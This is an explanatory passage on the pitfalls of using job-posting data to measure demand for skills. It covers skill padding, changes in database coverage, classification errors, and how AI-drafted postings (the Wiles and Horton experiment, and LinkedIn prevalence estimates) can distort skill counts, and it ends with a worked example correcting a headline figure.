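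Employers also pad the list of skills, since adding one more tool takes little effort and they can still hire someone who lacks it. They tend to ask for more when there are many applicants. Padding makes demand look too high, especially for fashionable skills, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much. The Workshift article calls for studies that compare posted requirements with the people hired. Until then, researchers can separate "required" from "preferred" skills and read the words around each mention, as Indeed Hiring Lab did for AI.

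Job advertisements also understate demand for skills that employers take for granted and so don't list. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 83 percent of respondents used AI tools at work, but only about 47 percent of US software postings on Indeed mentioned AI in April 2026. The survey and the postings cover different groups, and using a tool doesn't mean that an employer requires it, but the gap suggests that many employers whose developers use AI don't mention it in their advertisements. Surveys of people already in the job are a better source for such skills.

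### Changes and errors in the database

A database can also change while the labor market stays the same. Lightcast's sources number more than 50,000 in Westby and colleagues' paper, more than 65,000 in a Federal Reserve note (2026), and more than 220,000 in Lightcast's own account, which includes past sources. According to the Federal Reserve note, changes in the mix of jobs posted online also make comparisons over long periods difficult.

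Suppose a provider has 100,000 developer postings, and 10 percent name an AI skill. It then adds a startup job board with 20,000 postings, of which 40 percent name one. The share of postings that name an AI skill rises to 15 percent, although no employer has changed an advertisement. Researchers can guard against this by following the same employers or websites throughout. They should also download all years at once, so that one version of the skill taxonomy applies to the whole period.

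Assigning postings to occupations is another source of error. The team behind the Workshift article tested four public programs that do this from job titles alone, using 65,645 titles with known codes. The programs chose the correct detailed occupation only 30 to 49 percent of the time. Lightcast's system wasn't tested, but any system may struggle to separate a software developer from a programmer or web developer. Combined figures for all computing jobs are less affected.

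Software that extracts skills can also do much worse on new postings than on its own test data. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested the part of their program that picks out sentences about skills, using a measure that combines false alarms and misses. It scored 98 out of 100 on sentences built in the same way as its training data, but between 69 and 77 when three AI models judged its decisions on new postings.

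The judges agreed with 58 to 73 percent of the sentences the program had marked as skills. They thought 12 to 19 percent of the sentences it had rejected also described skills. Since the program had marked about half of all sentences, these figures imply that it missed roughly 16 to 19 percent of the skill sentences. A later step removes many of the wrongly marked sentences by discarding weak matches, but it can't recover the sentences already rejected. The judges make mistakes too, so these are rough estimates.

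Random errors in classifying job postings tend to make real changes look smaller. Suppose the true junior share falls from 30 to 20 percent, but software misclassifies one in five junior postings as senior and one in five senior postings as junior. The measured share falls from 38 to 32 percent, so a 10-point drop looks like a 6-point drop. Errors that depend on wording can instead show a change that never happened. Employers can now use generative AI to write postings, which could change the wording even when the jobs stay the same.

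### When a chatbot writes the advertisement

The best evidence on AI-written advertisements comes from a field experiment on a large online marketplace for freelance work. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) studied 181,962 employers who began writing their first post there between June 7 and July 20, 2023. The site offered a randomly chosen group an AI-written first draft. Employers who accepted wrote a sentence or two about the job, and the model turned this into a full post, including a list of skills, that they could edit. About three quarters accepted the offer, and most left the draft unchanged.

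The table shows results from the 2024 draft of the paper. The last row covers all employers in the experiment, including those who never published a post.

| Outcome | No AI offered | AI offered |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who published their post | 24.8% | 30.4% |
| Median length of a post | 56 words | 88 words |
| Applications per post | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Posts that led to a hire within 14 days | 19.2% | 15.7% |
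| Employers who hired anyone | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Offering employers AI help with writing job posts increased the number of posts per 1,000 employers from 248 to 304, but about 48 of every 1,000 employers made a hire with or without the offer. The current version of the study, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), estimates that the offer made employers 19 percent more likely to post a job and still finds no increase in hires. It also estimates that employers spent 44 percent less time writing posts. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports a revised estimate that posts were 15 percent less likely to lead to a hire.

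Wiles and Horton offer two explanations. One is that easier writing drew in employers who had little intention of hiring, some of whom only wanted to see who would apply. The other is that the drafts were vaguer, so applicants were less likely to suit the job. The data give some support to both, since employers offered AI contacted fewer applicants for interviews and their posts were more alike.

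If ordinary companies reacted in the same way, postings would overstate hiring more as AI drafting spread. This could be one small reason why openings and hires have moved apart since 2024. But the effect is probably much smaller for established employers. On this site, only a quarter of first-time employers finished their post without AI, while those who had posted before finished 92 percent of the posts they started. Even if AI led experienced employers to finish every post, their completed posts would increase by only about 9 percent, unless they also started more.

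AI drafting also changed how many skills the posts listed for some types of job. The average for software jobs rose about 7 percent, from 4.47 to 4.77. It fell by 9 percent for administrative jobs, and the overall average hardly changed. Some of the difference may come from the extra employers, whose jobs may have differed from the others. But a researcher who saw only the software posts might conclude that the work had become more demanding.

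AI drafting can also change the type of skill a posting lists. One employer wanted someone to build an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in certain business publications, and the AI draft added "attention to detail" and "time management skills". Wiles told MIT Sloan that a draft might call for an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering instead of a programmer with at least four years' experience who knows Python and Julia. Drafts like these would increase mentions of general abilities, reduce mentions of programming languages and leave more postings without a specified number of years' experience. Studies of developer postings have reported all three changes and attributed some of them to changes in the work.

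Whether chatbots could have caused those changes depends on how many employers used them. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 304.3 million LinkedIn job postings for AI-written text. Its method estimates the share of such text in a large collection instead of judging each posting. By October 2023, about 3 to 4 percent of all postings contained it. Among small firms the share was 5 to 10 percent, with engineering and sales near the top of that range. For some jobs at small firms founded after 2015, it reached 10 to 15 percent.

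These shares are too small to explain most of the changes reported for 2023. For example, the share of developer postings with no stated experience requirement rose 4.4 points between October 2022 and October 2023. If AI wrote 4 percent of postings and always left out any experience requirement the employer would otherwise have stated, it would account for at most 2.8 points of that rise. The actual effect was probably far smaller, since many employers would have told the chatbot how much experience they wanted.

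The timing also casts doubt on Meisenbacher and colleagues' suggestion that AI writing explains why US advertisements became much easier to read in the months after ChatGPT's release. Liang and colleagues found that AI text began to spread in small firms' postings only about five months after the release. So few postings seem unlikely to have changed the national average so soon.

The risk is much greater for later years. Liang and colleagues' job-posting data end in October 2023, when AI use seemed to have leveled off, but they note that newer models may simply write text that is harder to detect. Suppose employers now draft 60 percent of developer postings with AI, and one in ten of those drafts adds "problem solving" where the employer wouldn't have written it. The share of postings asking for problem solving would rise by 6 percentage points even if no job had changed.

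Researchers can reduce this risk by giving more weight to skills that a chatbot is unlikely to add unprompted, such as a particular database product, than to stock phrases about communication. Length and detail no longer reliably show which employers are serious. In the group without AI, employers who spent more time on a post usually wrote a longer one and attracted more applicants, but AI drafts were all about the same length.

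### Checking a headline

Suppose a headline reads "Demand for skill X doubled in a year". The figures behind this example are invented, but each correction is based on a problem described above.

| What the researcher counts | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developer postings that mention X | 1,000 | 2,000 | +100% |
| The same, with one definition of X for both years | 1,250 | 2,000 | +60% |
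| Only postings where X is part of the job | 1,200 | 1,700 | +42% |
| Only employers covered in both years | 1,200 | 1,375 | +15% |
| Share of those employers' developer postings | 1.20% | 1.25% | +4% |
| People with skill X whom those employers hired | 480 | 490 | +2% |

Few job advertisements mentioned generative AI skills to begin with, so mentions can grow quickly and still be rare. If 1 percent of developer postings mentioned these skills in the first year, even a real doubling would leave 98 percent of postings without a mention.

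During the year, the provider added several new phrases to its definition of X. Another 250 of the first year's postings contain those phrases. Reading the matches shows that 50 postings from the first year and 300 from the second mention X only in a description of the company, so these are removed.

The mix of employers also changed. The provider began collecting postings from a job board popular with startups, and these account for 325 of the remaining 1,700. The startups may really want X, but they may have wanted it just as much the year before, when the database didn't include them.

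Among employers covered in both years, the total number of developer postings rose from 100,000 to 110,000, so most of the remaining increase in postings asking for X came from more developer hiring overall. The share of developer postings asking for X rose by only 0.05 percentage points.

These employers hired 480 people with the skill in the first year and 490 in the second, according to online profiles. This check is imperfect because people may add a skill to their profiles when it becomes fashionable.

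Asking the same questions can also reveal growth that a simple count would miss. If 1,000 postings had listed X in both years while the total fell from 100,000 to 50,000, the headline would have shown no change, although the share listing X had doubled from 1% to 2%.
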